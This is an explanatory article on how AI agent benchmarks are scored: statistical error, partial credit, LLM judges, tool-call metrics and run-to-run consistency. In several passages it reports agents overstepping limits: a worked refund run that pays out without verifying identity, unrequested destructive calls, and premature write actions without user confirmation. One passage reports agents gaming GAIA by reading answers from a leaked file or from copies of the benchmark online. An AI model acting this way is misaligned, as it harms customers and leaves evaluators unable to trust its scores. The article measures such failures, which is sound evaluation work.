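An agent that passes 35 of 50 tasks has a success rate of 70% and a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 57% to 83%. If a second agent passes 30 of 50, its rate is ten points lower, but the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 points, so this is weak evidence that the first agent is better. Comparing them task by task usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference, because it removes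 some of the variation caused by tasks that are easy or hard for both agents.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. An evaluator needs about 900 tasks to get a 95% interval of three points either side of a 70% score. Few of the benchmarks described here are that large. OSWorld 2.0, for example, has 108 tasks.

The formula also assumes that task outcomes are independent. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, such as "create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one", and an agent that fails one task from a template may well fail the others. At a success rate of 70%, the standard error is between 1.6 points, if all 812 tasks are independent, and 3.0 points, if tasks from the same template always pass or fail together.

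Some leaderboards now publish margins of error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also gives results for APEX-Agents, a separate benchmark, where Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% ± 3.9 and Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0% ± 4.1. The ranges overlap, so first and second place could easily change with a different set of tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) adds that running only some of a benchmark's tasks can give nearly the right score and still lead to the wrong choice between two agents, for example if all the tasks come from one code repository where the weaker agent happens to do well.

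Evaluators repeat runs and compute pass@k and pass^k to measure whether an agent would pass the same task again, which the standard error does not show.

### Credit for unfinished work

Pass/fail scoring gives every failed run the same zero, so it doesn't show how far each agent got. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, found that two agents tied on roughly 75% of comparisons when only success counted, and on roughly 35% when their progress counted too.

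Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, proposed a progress rate. They divided each task into K subgoals and defined progress after t steps as

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

where sᵢ here is the state after step i, and f is 1 if that state satisfies subgoal gₖ and 0 otherwise. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, an agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge earns 0.25. Because the formula takes the maximum, an agent keeps its credit even if it later undoes the work. Ma and colleagues also had to rewrite about 5% of the problems so that only one sequence of subgoals led to the goal, which is a milder form of the trouble with recorded demonstrations.

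*TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a software company and sets 175 tasks such as managing code, contacting colleagues and filling in spreadsheets. Each task has checkpoints worth different numbers of points, and the score is

S = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full

where S_full is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns four points out of five scores 0.4, and the fifth point raises its score to 1. The best model in the published results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. It follows that it earned about 26% of the available points on the tasks it failed.

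Without the bonus for finishing, the gap between the two kinds of score can be much wider. In OSWorld 2.0, where each task has about 27 checkpoints, Claude Opus 4.8 had an average partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high. The partial score alone can overstate how much office work an agent can do, because an expense claim with most of its fields filled in is of little use until someone finds the error and submits it.

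Partial credit can also give the same score to very different failures. Suppose the refund task has four checkpoints worth one point each: finding the customer, verifying identity, reading order 418 and issuing the refund. Run B skips the identity check, so it earns three points despite paying out money without authorisation. An agent that does everything except issue the refund also earns three points and leaves the customer waiting.

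*WebArena-Pro* reduces this problem by letting some checkpoints depend on others, so that when a prerequisite fails, everything that depends on it fails too. If the identity check were a prerequisite for the refund, run B would drop to two points and the agent that stopped early would keep its three. The evaluator still has to decide which steps depend on which, and a missing dependency or a badly chosen weight changes the score.

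The meaning of "pass" also needs checking when a benchmark gives partial credit. A task in *WebArena-Pro* counts as a success only if the agent meets every criterion. In *AgencyBench* (2026), a score of 60% is enough, so its pass rate includes work that is incomplete or partly wrong.

### Reports, designs and other open-ended work

Final-state checks work badly when many different results would be acceptable. An evaluator can't tell whether a market report is useful or a web page is well designed by comparing it with a reference file. Fixed checks also stop working on live websites when prices and layouts change. Evaluators usually handle both problems by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for the work, and asking an LLM judge to apply it.

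Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA to avoid this. They argued that a model used as a judge has to be stronger than the model it grades, so it can't evaluate the newest systems, and that it may have subtle biases such as preferring whichever answer comes first. Their objection is strongest when the judge must give an overall grade. Checking whether a report includes last year's sales figures takes less skill than writing the report. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore gives its judges lists of yes/no questions, and its developers tested each judge prompt on correct results and on plausible wrong ones. They checked results with code wherever they could, and judges account for only 11.53% of the total score.

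On live websites, a judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it is shown. *WebRetriever* (2026) notes that judges given only the final screenshot miss what happened earlier, but giving them the whole trajectory uses many more tokens.

*AgencyBench* uses code to score results with a definite answer and LLM judges to score qualities such as a game's appearance. Four human experts scored 50 of its tasks with the same rubrics, and their agreement with the judges was close to perfect (kappa = 0.93). This is good evidence that the judges applied the rubrics as people would, but it doesn't show that the rubrics cover everything a client would care about.

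A rubric can change the result even where good tests exist. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also accounts for design preferences and an LLM judge's assessment of code quality. In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), GPT-5.5 led on the basic rate with 56.8%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 46.5%, but Fable 5 came first on the tasteful rate with 29.1%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-5.5. A team maintaining the code for years would probably care more about the tasteful ranking, provided its engineers agree with the judge about what makes code good.

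## Scoring tool calls, 2023 to 2026

Tool-level metrics score an agent's individual tool calls, which can help locate the error in a failed run and reveal faults in runs that passed. When an agent fails a refund task, a grader that checks only the final database can't show whether the agent chose the wrong tool, mistyped an order number or misread a reply. Developers need to know which error occurred because the fixes differ. A clearer tool description may prevent a wrong choice of tool, but it won't help an agent that miscopies order numbers.

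### The decisions inside one call

An agent first decides whether to call a tool, then chooses one and fills in the arguments. The call executes or fails, and the agent has to use the result. An error at one stage may not show up at the next. In run B of the refund task, `get_order(419)` names a suitable tool and executes, but it opens the wrong order.

To measure whether an agent calls tools when it should, evaluators mix requests that need a tool with requests that don't. *ASA* (2026) does this with 1,600 requests involving mathematics, code, search and translation. Suppose that 60 of 100 requests need a tool, and an agent calls one for 57 of those and for 8 of the other 40. Its recall is 57/60, or 95%, and its precision is 57/65, or 88%. Its false-trigger rate is 8/40, or 20%, so its rate of correct abstention is 80%. A test with only requests that need tools would miss the eight unnecessary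 calls.

Precision and recall also apply to the choice of tools. If a task requires certain calls, then

recall = required calls made / required calls

precision = required calls made / all calls made.

Recall falls when the agent omits a required call, and precision falls when it makes unnecessary ones. Both scores also depend on how results are combined across tasks. *M^3-Bench* (2025) pools the calls from all tasks before dividing, whereas the MultiCAT-Bench metrics described in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) average each task's ratio. If an agent makes the one call required by a short task and none of the nine required by a long one, its pooled recall is 10% and its average recall is 50%.

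Selection accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks the correct next tool. Argument accuracy is the share of calls to a suitable tool that have the right arguments. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) also measures an invented-tool rate, the share of attempted calls that name a tool that doesn't exist. The broader execution error rate covers every call that fails or that the system rejects.

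For the refund task, suppose the evaluator requires one call each to `get_customer`, `verify_identity`, `get_order(418)` and `issue_refund(418)`, in that order.

| Metric | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall over required tools | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Precision | 4/5 | 3/11 |
| Selection accuracy | 4/5 | 1/11 |
| Argument accuracy | 5/5 | 9/11 |
| Invented-tool rate | 0/5 | 0/11 |
| Calls accepted by the system | 5/5 | 10/11 |

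Both runs have a perfect task score, but the skipped identity check lowers run B's recall to 3/4. The skipped check doesn't affect the share of accepted calls, which falls only because the refund on order 481 was rejected. Run A loses some precision for reading the order again after the refund, although this is a sensible precaution. Run B scores lowest on selection accuracy because `verify_identity` remains the correct next tool after the customer lookup, and the agent never calls it.

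A call can also run without error and still be of no use, so a low execution error rate can hide failure at the task. Ouajdi and colleagues tested small Qwen models on 200 tasks, with up to eight turns for each. When the 9-billion-parameter model worked without written reasoning, 17% of its calls named tools that didn't exist. Turning on reasoning cut this to 0.08%, and the model produced a final answer on 53.5% of tasks. One method of further training then kept execution errors at almost zero but reduced the share of tasks with a final answer to 17.5%. The retrained model averaged 6.68 successful calls per task but usually ran out of turns or stopped without answering.

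### From text overlap to syntax trees

Two widely used benchmarks from 2023 measured tool use less directly. One of them, API-Bank, consists of dialogues in which a model can call APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data or actions from other software. According to *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), its metrics include ROUGE-L and BLEU, which measure how much a response's wording overlaps with a reference. Overlap is a reasonable guide to prose quality but a poor one for tool calls, since `issue_refund(481)` and `issue_refund(418)` are almost the same text but pass different arguments.

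ToolBench covered far more tools, which it took from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. It reported how often an agent's final answer passed and how often that answer beat a competing one. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) objects that such scores don't show whether a failure came from the choice of tool, the order of calls or the arguments. A model may also call the wrong tools and still answer correctly from memory.

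The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) grades the call itself, mainly by comparing abstract syntax trees (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). A parser turns the text of a call into a tree that contains the function's name and arguments but leaves out spacing and punctuation. The grader then checks the name, the parameters and their types against the function's definition and a reference answer. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains that lists must have their items in the right order, and that when a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole request.

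Because the grader doesn't have to run the tools, the method works for thousands of functions. But it can't show that a call would succeed, so early versions of BFCL also executed some calls and compared the output with that of the reference call. They also tested whether models abstained when none of the listed functions was relevant to the request.

### Multi-turn tests and the decision to ask

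In September 2024, the Gorilla project announced version 3 of its leaderboard, BFCL, which added conversations with several user turns. The agent works with simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. After each turn, the grader checks that the services are in the same state as the reference calls would leave them. It also checks that the results the agent has obtained so far include every result the reference calls returned.

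The second requirement matters for actions that only read information. If run A were the reference, run B would fail because the agent never obtained a result from `verify_identity`. The six readings of order 418 would not affect the score, because BFCL doesn't count extra calls that leave the state unchanged.

Abstention is harder to test in a conversation, because an agent that lacks some information should usually ask for it. Two of BFCL's four multi-turn categories leave a necessary function or value out of one turn, and the benchmark's instructions define a request for the missing information as the right response. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the grader skips that turn. If a user wants to buy shares but doesn't name the company, the agent gets no credit for asking which one, and a guess isn't checked on that turn, though the unwanted order may cause a mismatch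 later. If the agent asks again on the next turn, to confirm the order, it fails, because the user's lines come from a fixed script and never answer questions.

Liu and Han then built a better test from the same material. Each incomplete request has a complete counterpart, and they selected 223 pairs in which the complete request requires an action that changes something, such as placing an order or writing a file. Their score averages how often the agent attempts such an action when the request is complete and how often it holds back when the request is incomplete. An agent that always acts or never acts scores 50%.

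GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. The average of these rates, 80.7%, was the highest of seven models, although the next four were within four points. GPT-5.4 came sixth on the official BFCL score for the same incomplete items, with 32.7%, well behind an open model with 9 billion parameters. When Liu and Han added a line to its prompt telling it not to ask questions, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but its ability to tell complete requests from incomplete ones did not detectably change. Tuning an agent to the official score would probably make it act on more incomplete requests.

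Version 4 of BFCL, from July 2025, adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to prompt format, according to *BFCL-v4*, part of the documentation for EvalScope, a separate evaluation program. Patil and colleagues reported around then that the best models did very well on single calls but still had trouble with memory, long tasks and deciding when not to act.

### Longer tasks and larger sets of tools

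TRAJECT-Bench (He et al.) scores the choice of tools separately from the choice of arguments, in tasks that need from three to more than ten tools. It has 5,670 queries and uses 1,228 working tools collected from RapidAPI. Some queries need several independent calls, and others need a chain in which each call depends on an earlier result. Many of the independent-call queries come in an easy version, which spells out what the user wants, and a hard version, which only implies it. For example, one easy query says to sort hotels by review score, while the hard version asks for "hotels with good record".

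Exact match is 1 if the agent called the same tools as the reference, ignoring arguments, and 0 otherwise. Inclusion, or recall, is the share of reference tools that the agent called. A third metric checks the arguments.

| Model, independent calls | Exact match, easy | Exact match, hard | Inclusion, hard | Arguments, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 66.8% | 79.4% |
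| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6% | 13.5% | 55.4% | 60.3% |

These 2025 models are well behind current ones, but their pattern of errors is still informative. On hard queries, Claude 3.7 found more than half of the required tools on average but rarely the exact set. Indirect wording lowered scores for tool choice much more than scores for arguments. For Claude 4, exact match fell by 40 points while the argument score fell by less than five, so a developer would gain more from improving how the agent interprets requests than how it formats calls.

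*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 101 tasks using live services reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. The tasks draw on 260 tools and need 5.4 tool calls on average. Because a fixed answer would soon go out of date, a second agent carries out a checked plan at the same time as the agent under test, and an LLM judge compares their results. GPT-5 had the highest success rate, at 58.4%.

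Yin and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types. An agent could overlook a requirement, answer from memory instead of calling a tool, plan endlessly without acting, or pick the wrong tool. It could also send malformed arguments, send valid arguments with the wrong content, or misread a correct result. Valid arguments with the wrong content were the most common fault, causing failures on 16% to 25% of all tasks for the strongest models and on more than 40% for weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 mini. Malformed arguments were negligible for the strongest models but affected 48% of tasks for Llama 3.3 70B.

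An execution error rate would therefore have shown Llama's main problem but not GPT-5's, because a search for the wrong thing still executes. The contrast with TRAJECT-Bench may come partly from the tasks. In LiveMCP-101, an agent often has to work out an argument from earlier results, such as which arena a basketball team plays in, before it can search for hotels nearby.

Computer-use agents face a further choice, since they can often do the same job by clicking through a program or by calling a tool. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, added 158 tools to OSWorld's desktop tasks. Reviewers judged that tools would make 250 of the tasks more efficient and would not help with the other 111. The tool invocation rate is

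TIR = (n_t + n_g) / (N_t + N_g)

where N_t is the number of tasks that benefit from tools and n_t is how many of those the agent completed using one. N_g is the number of tasks that don't benefit, and n_g is how many of those it completed without one.

The highest tool invocation rate for a single model was 36.3%, for Claude 4 Sonnet, and Jia and colleagues took this as evidence that models use tools too little. But a run counts towards the rate only if it succeeds, so Claude's rate couldn't exceed its success rate of 43.3%. Claude made the approved choice in 36.3/43.3, or 84%, of its successful runs. The low figure mostly reflects tasks it failed, perhaps for reasons unrelated to tools. Counting only successful runs also helps to explain why Jia and colleagues found that models with higher tool invocation rates were more accurate.

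### How the choice of tools on offer affects an agent

Agents in companies may have access to hundreds of tools, many of them similar. In a study by He and colleagues, models confused tools such as a Spotify search and a YouTube Music search. Larger tool catalogues also make prompts longer.

In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) ran a controlled experiment on what happens when the scaffold shows the model fewer tools. They wrote 102 tasks, split equally between calendars, email and files, and 100 simulated tools that always return the same outputs. Some tools are deliberate distractions. For instance, when the task is to move a dentist's appointment, `create_event` is related but wrong, and `update_event` is right but premature until the agent has found the appointment's ID. Other distractions are near-duplicates, risky actions such as deleting a file, and tools from unrelated fields.

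Four models attempted every task under six conditions, for a total of 2,448 runs. In one condition, the model saw all 100 tools. In two others, it saw only the five or ten tools whose descriptions shared the most words with the task. In a fourth, a "state-aware" filter showed it every tool whose required inputs were already available. The last two conditions used a planning program, which worked out the shortest sequence of tools that would reach the goal and showed the model either the whole sequence or only the next tool in it.

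Babu and Iyer counted a wrong-tool call whenever the model's choice differed from the correct next tool. They counted a premature action when the model chose a tool that writes, sends, updates, shares or deletes something before that action was appropriate.

| Tools shown | Average number per step | Success rate | Wrong-tool calls per task | Premature actions per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
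| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Best 5 by keyword | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 0.03 |
| Best 10 by keyword | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 0.06 |
| State-aware | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 | 0.00 |
| Whole planned sequence | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Next planned tool only | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A shorter list did not help by itself. The models did worse with five tools chosen by keyword than with all 100, because the short list could leave out the tool they needed or keep several misleading ones. The near-perfect results at the bottom of the table are less impressive than they look, because a model that sees only the correct next tool cannot choose the wrong one, and the planning program relied on exact descriptions of every tool's inputs and effects, which few companies have. The results are more useful as evidence that, at least in a simulation where tools never break down, the models' main difficulty was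 choosing between tools, since correct choices nearly eliminated the failures.

The results for individual models also show that a model with a high success rate can still make dangerous calls. With all 100 tools, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task but averaged 1.10 wrong-tool calls and 0.11 premature actions per task. That is about eleven premature actions in 102 tasks, and the overall average implies that Nova made most of the premature actions in the all-tools condition. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed only 48% of tasks. A developer comparing success rates would choose Nova, probably rightly, but would not know that it sometimes tried to change things too early.

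Other experiments varied the number of tools on more realistic tasks. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools instead of only those relevant to the program in use, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Shuffling the order of the tool descriptions raised it to 22.7%, so some of the five-point drop could be noise. When Yin and colleagues increased the number of MCP servers (programs that each provide a group of tools) from 6 to 15, the weaker models did worse, but the strongest did about as well as before. Current models are stronger still and may cope with more tools.

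Some tool catalogues are too large to fit in a prompt, so a search program has to pick a shortlist. The agent can't call a tool that the search missed, so the agent's recall can't exceed the search's. He et al. retrieved 20 tools for each query. The search found between 84% and 95% of the required tools for easy queries but only 46% to 59% for hard ones. Claude 4's exact match on hard queries fell from 44.5% to about 3% or less. An evaluator who saw only the final answers might have blamed the model for this drop, though the fault was in the search. Searching again before each step, using the results so far, raised exact match to 47.2%.

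*Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) tests this stage on a much larger scale, using the 46,984 functions in ToolBench's catalogue. It compares agents that search with the user's own words with agents that first draft a plan and then search for each step. The main metrics are precision and recall over five retrieved functions, scored against those in ToolBench's recorded solution. The experiment doesn't execute the functions, so it measures whether agents find the right tools but not whether they would use them well.

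### Valid alternatives and dangerous calls

Nearly all of these metrics rely on reference calls, which, like Mind2Web's recordings, may show only one of several good solutions. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that their wrong-tool count can penalise a valid alternative. Liu and Han found that an agent could fail one of BFCL's multi-turn tests for writing a value in a different notation or finishing some work a turn early. They confirmed that 31 items had faulty reference answers. They also cite an audit of four tool-calling leaderboards in which automatic grades differed from human judgments 18.5% of the time.

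GPT-5 mini answered 38.0% of the hard queries in TRAJECT-Bench correctly but matched the reference tools on only 15.5%. It therefore gave a correct answer with a different set of tools on at least 22.5% of the queries. Some of those runs may have included a harmless extra call, and in others the model may have already known the answer, so the figure doesn't measure valid alternatives alone. The gap still shows that exact match is a poor substitute for a task score.

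Evaluators can make the comparison less strict. *CONFETTI* (2025) still matches function names exactly but scores text arguments by meaning, so "the kettle arrived broken" could match "damaged kettle". This would be risky for an order number stored as text, where a small difference matters. When He and colleagues removed tools that did the same job as another, they left fewer valid alternatives but also made the catalogue tidier than a real one.

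Another approach is to check what the extra calls did. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran each of the 128 functions in BFCL's multi-turn tests, compared the simulated service before and after, and found that 49 functions change something. Two people and two language models then judged which of those were destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, spend money or act in the physical world. The final list of 24 includes every function that at least one of the four judged destructive, so a few entries, such as creating a support ticket, are debatable.

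With these labels, a program can replay existing logs and separately count unrequested destructive calls, repeated writes and redundant reads. In run B it would count five redundant reads of order 418, which are wasteful but harmless. It would count a second $60 refund in a different category. The ranking of 11 open models hardly changed from the official one, but the leading model lost 14.5 percentage points because of unrequested destructive calls. A company using the official leaderboard would have picked the same model without learning about those calls.

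Kovalenko and Redchych also gave the agents a simulated user who answers when an agent proposes a destructive action. Of the 712 conversations that required such an action, no model completed more than six while getting the user's confirmation before every destructive call. Whether this is a fault depends on the rules the agent must follow. A user who has just asked an agent to delete a file may not want to be asked to confirm, but in τ-bench's shop the agent must get an explicit yes before it changes an order.

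## Repeating the same task to measure consistency, 2024 to 2026

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even with the same tools and starting state. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a different choice early in a run can change the next tool call, what the agent observes and eventually the result. An evaluator who runs each task only once can't tell whether a success is repeatable.

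### What one run per task can hide

*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests computer-use agents on business software. On one task, three runs from the same starting state produced scores from 0 to 0.679. On an expense reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. An evaluator who saw only one run could have concluded that either model was far better, depending on the run.

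Random variation between runs only partly cancels out over a whole benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The success rate from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run chosen. For comparison, the top score on that benchmark had recently taken six months to rise by six points.

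Evaluators often try to remove randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token every time. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two agents' single-run scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Averaging five runs of each agent cuts this to just under one point. Extra runs don't reduce the error from having too few tasks.

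### pass@k and pass^k

An average over several runs is more stable, but it doesn't show whether the agent fails the same tasks every time. Evaluators use two other metrics for that. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

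pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Chen and colleagues introduced the first estimator in 2021 with the coding benchmark HumanEval, and Yao and colleagues added the second in 2024 with τ-bench.

If an agent succeeds on three of five runs and k is 2, there are ten possible pairs of runs. One pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9, and three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.36. That method overestimates pass^2 on average because it allows the same successful run to count twice.

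Two hypothetical agents both average 80% on a set of ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks and fails the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| k | Steady agent, pass@k | Steady agent, pass^k | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
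| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | above 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | above 0.99 | 0.17 |

With one run per task, the steady agent always scores 8 out of 10. The erratic agent scores 10 about one time in nine and 6 or lower about one time in eight.

The erratic agent is the better choice for a programmer who can generate five patches, test them all and keep one that works. Pass@k suits this use, but a high pass@k is worth much less if nobody can tell which of the five attempts is correct. In customer service, the first attempt usually takes effect immediately, and Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for such work.

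If requests are spread evenly over the ten tasks, both agents fail 20 requests in every 100, so a low pass^k doesn't mean that more customers get a bad result. But the company can learn which two kinds of request the steady agent fails and send those to a person. It can't do that with the erratic agent, which may also refuse one customer a refund that it gave to another in the same position.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. It must therefore have solved a sizeable group of tasks almost every time, and many of the others only sometimes or almost never.

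Low variation can mean that a model fails consistently. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models, whose average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The results of the four models that did best on the longest tasks varied much more as tasks grew longer. Those of the other six did not, because these models failed long tasks more uniformly. Mistral Nemo's success rate, for example, fell from 53.5% to 8.1%.

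### Consistency in result, path and cost

pass^k covers only whether runs succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also measured whether an agent takes a similar path each time and uses a similar amount of time and money. They borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, where engineers assess reliability separately from average performance.

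They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were GAIA's 165 validation questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times. Outcome consistency is

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two.

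Trajectory consistency has two parts. For the mix of actions, Rabanser and colleagues count how often each type of action occurs in each run, then compare every pair of runs:

C_mix = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence

The divergence is 0 when two runs use every type of action in the same proportions and 1 when they have no types in common. The other part compares the order of actions:

C_order = 1 − average (edit distance / length of the longer run)

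The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Resource consistency is

C_res = exp(−average of σ/μ)

where σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of each resource, such as cost, time or number of API calls. It covers successful runs only, because failed runs may be cheap or expensive for other reasons.

If runs A and B of the refund task were two attempts by the same agent, the scores would be as follows.

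| Measure | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Both runs pass | 1.00 |
| Mix of actions | 1 − 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Order of actions | 1 − 7/11 | 0.36 |
| Resources (calls, tokens and time) | exp(−0.62) | 0.54 |

The last two scores show that the runs were very different despite the identical result, but not which difference mattered. Only one of the seven edits involves the missing identity check, and the other six come from repeated readings and the rejected refund. An agent that skipped the check exactly the same way every time would score 1 on all four measures.

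### Changed conditions and stated confidence

Rabanser and colleagues also tested robustness, which they define as the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. In one test they injected faults, such as failed API calls, with a probability of 0.2. A robust agent might try again or use another source rather than treat the error as a search with no results, as a fragile agent might. In another test they changed the format of the tools and data, for example by renaming fields. In the third they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction.

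To measure predictability, they asked each agent how confident it was after it finished. The main score is

P = 1 − average of (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. They also separated two qualities that this score combines. Calibration is good if the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that states 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which results to check.

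Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They report rule violations and their severity separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### Results for 15 models

Success rates rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. For example, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate on GAIA rose from 52.5% to 76.2%, while overall reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

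Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's live dashboard, still covered the same 15 models in late November 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it has no results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra. The figures below come from the dashboard's pages for GAIA, for Google's models, and for GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench.

| Model and benchmark | Success rate | Outcome | Mix of actions | Order of actions | Resources |
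| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

In every row, the mix of actions is more consistent than their order. Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern across the study and concluded that agents tend to choose similar actions each time but perform them in a different order. The changing order may be harmless, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit. Resource use also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, which makes an agent hard to budget for even when it succeeds.

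GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA's open-ended questions than on airline requests, so a consistency score from one kind of work may not apply to another. Claude 3 Haiku failed about four-fifths of its attempts but had an outcome consistency of 0.76 because it usually failed the same tasks. Small differences in outcome consistency on τ-bench mean little, since a single task going from five successes to three lowers it by 0.04.

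Most models handled faults and changed formats well but were more sensitive to rewording. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 97% of its normal success rate when tools failed but only 69% when the instructions were paraphrased. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 100% and 88%. Rabanser and colleagues call the greater sensitivity to rewording counterintuitive, but misreading a paraphrase, unlike a tool failure, produces no error message to alert the agent. Some of the drop could also come from paraphrases that lost a detail of the question.

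Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and even on τ-bench some strong models scored poorly. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 80.8% of the airline tasks with a discrimination score of 0.52, so a company could not have used its stated confidence to decide which cases a person should check. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, so its confidence would be more useful for choosing cases, but many failures would still go unchecked.

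Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust than smaller ones, but often no more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and therefore varies more between runs.

### Problems with the measurements

The formula for outcome consistency changed during the study. According to Princeton University, the original version scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five scored no better than an even split. Outcome consistency scores from the first preprint are therefore lower than the current ones and not comparable with them. The corrected formula slightly overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.20, although its true consistency is zero.

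The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file left accessible to them or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. They blocked both routes before publishing the final results.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, and acknowledge that this may overstate the consistency of agents that perform best at a higher temperature. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran at their providers' defaults. If more of the newer models are reasoning models, they may have been tested with more sampling randomness than the older ones, and the true gain in consistency over time could be larger than the measured one.

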